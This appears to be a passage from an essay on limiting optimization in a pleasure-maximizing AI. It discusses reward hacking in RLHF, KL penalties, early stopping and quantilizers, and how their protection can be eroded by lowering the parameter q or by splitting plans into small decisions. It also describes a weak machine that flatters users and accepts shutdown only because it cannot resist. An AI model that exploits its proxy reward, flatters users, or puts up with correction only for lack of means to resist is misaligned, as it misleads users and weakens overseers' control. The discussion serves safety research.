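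The route training takes also matters. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly replaced the reference policy with the current model. In theory, *k* rounds should lead to the same best policy as one round with the penalty divided by *k*. The two methods reached roughly the same proxy reward, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. So two models can have equally high proxy scores and still differ in how much they exploit the proxy.

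Developers can also stop training early, before the true score starts to fall. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes using a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop, which gave better results than a KL penalty. To use this method on a hedonic machine, designers would need a way to detect when measured pleasure had stopped tracking real pleasure. Early stopping also limits only the training, so the model could still search through a million plans once people put it to work.

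A further problem may appear only in more capable systems. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that the KL penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the reference policy is an ideal statistical learner that predicts what trusted people would do. They found signs of the problem in a language model, though they think today's systems are too weak to show it exactly as the theory describes.

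A quantilizer could have a similar problem if its trusted distribution came from a predictor. Even a good predictor's estimates of what people would do are uncertain in situations unlike any it has seen. If it gave a one-in-a-thousand chance to an action that people would take only once in a billion times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might take that action one time in ten. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the principle to "Don't do anything I mightn't do", so that an agent avoids actions the trusted people might refuse to take.

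### What caution costs

The bound that limits how much harm a quantilizer can do also limits what it can discover. If a researcher would think of a particular cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will propose it at most once in ten million. A quantilizer can improve on people mainly by choosing their best actions more often than they do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* says that much of the appeal of superintelligence comes from the hope that it could do things people don't know how to do, and that reducing the risk without losing that ability is an important open problem.

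Competition makes this loss harder to accept. If the scores of possible plans follow a bell curve, a plan from the top 1% is on average 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical one, and one from the top 0.1% is 3.4 better. A company that reduced *q* from 0.01 to 0.001 would therefore increase this advantage by about a quarter and raise the limit on every kind of harm tenfold. The company would keep most of the gain, while the harm could fall on anyone. Its competitors would then have a reason to do the same, even if they would all prefer that everyone stayed at 0.01.

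A regulator could require every company to use a minimum *q*, but an inspector would also have to check the trusted distribution and how many decisions the machine makes. A company could meet the requirement and still lose most of the protection by splitting each plan into many small decisions. The pressure to optimize harder is weaker for a company that would pay for the damage its machine caused, or whose customers could see when a machine was exploiting its score.

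A committed hedonist would also object that if the machine measures pleasure accurately, weakening it gives up an enormous amount of pleasure for things that hedonists don't value for their own sake. To a hedonist, weakening the machine makes sense only as protection against mistakes in the measurement or in hedonism itself.

### What a weak hedonic machine still gets wrong

Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization pressure, such as quantilizers, because testing a machine before deployment may not reveal a catastrophic objective. They define catastrophe by what happens as optimizing power grows without limit, so a weak machine can avoid catastrophe while keeping the objective that would cause it. That objective may still lead to injustice. If enough people are watching the match, the machine will rank leaving Jones in the transmitter room above rescuing him, and a quantilizer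 will often leave him there if the people it imitates often would.

A quantilizer also has trouble avoiding ordinary bad habits. Suppose that 5% of people's replies to a friend with a problem are flattery, and that users rate all of these replies in the top 10%. With *q* at 0.1, half of the machine's replies will be flattery, which is ten times the human rate and the maximum that the guarantee allows.

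A weak hedonic machine also doesn't value being corrected. It may let people switch it off because it hasn't found a way to stop them, or because the people it imitates wouldn't resist. Anyone with access to its settings could remove much of that protection by lowering *q*, without changing the objective.
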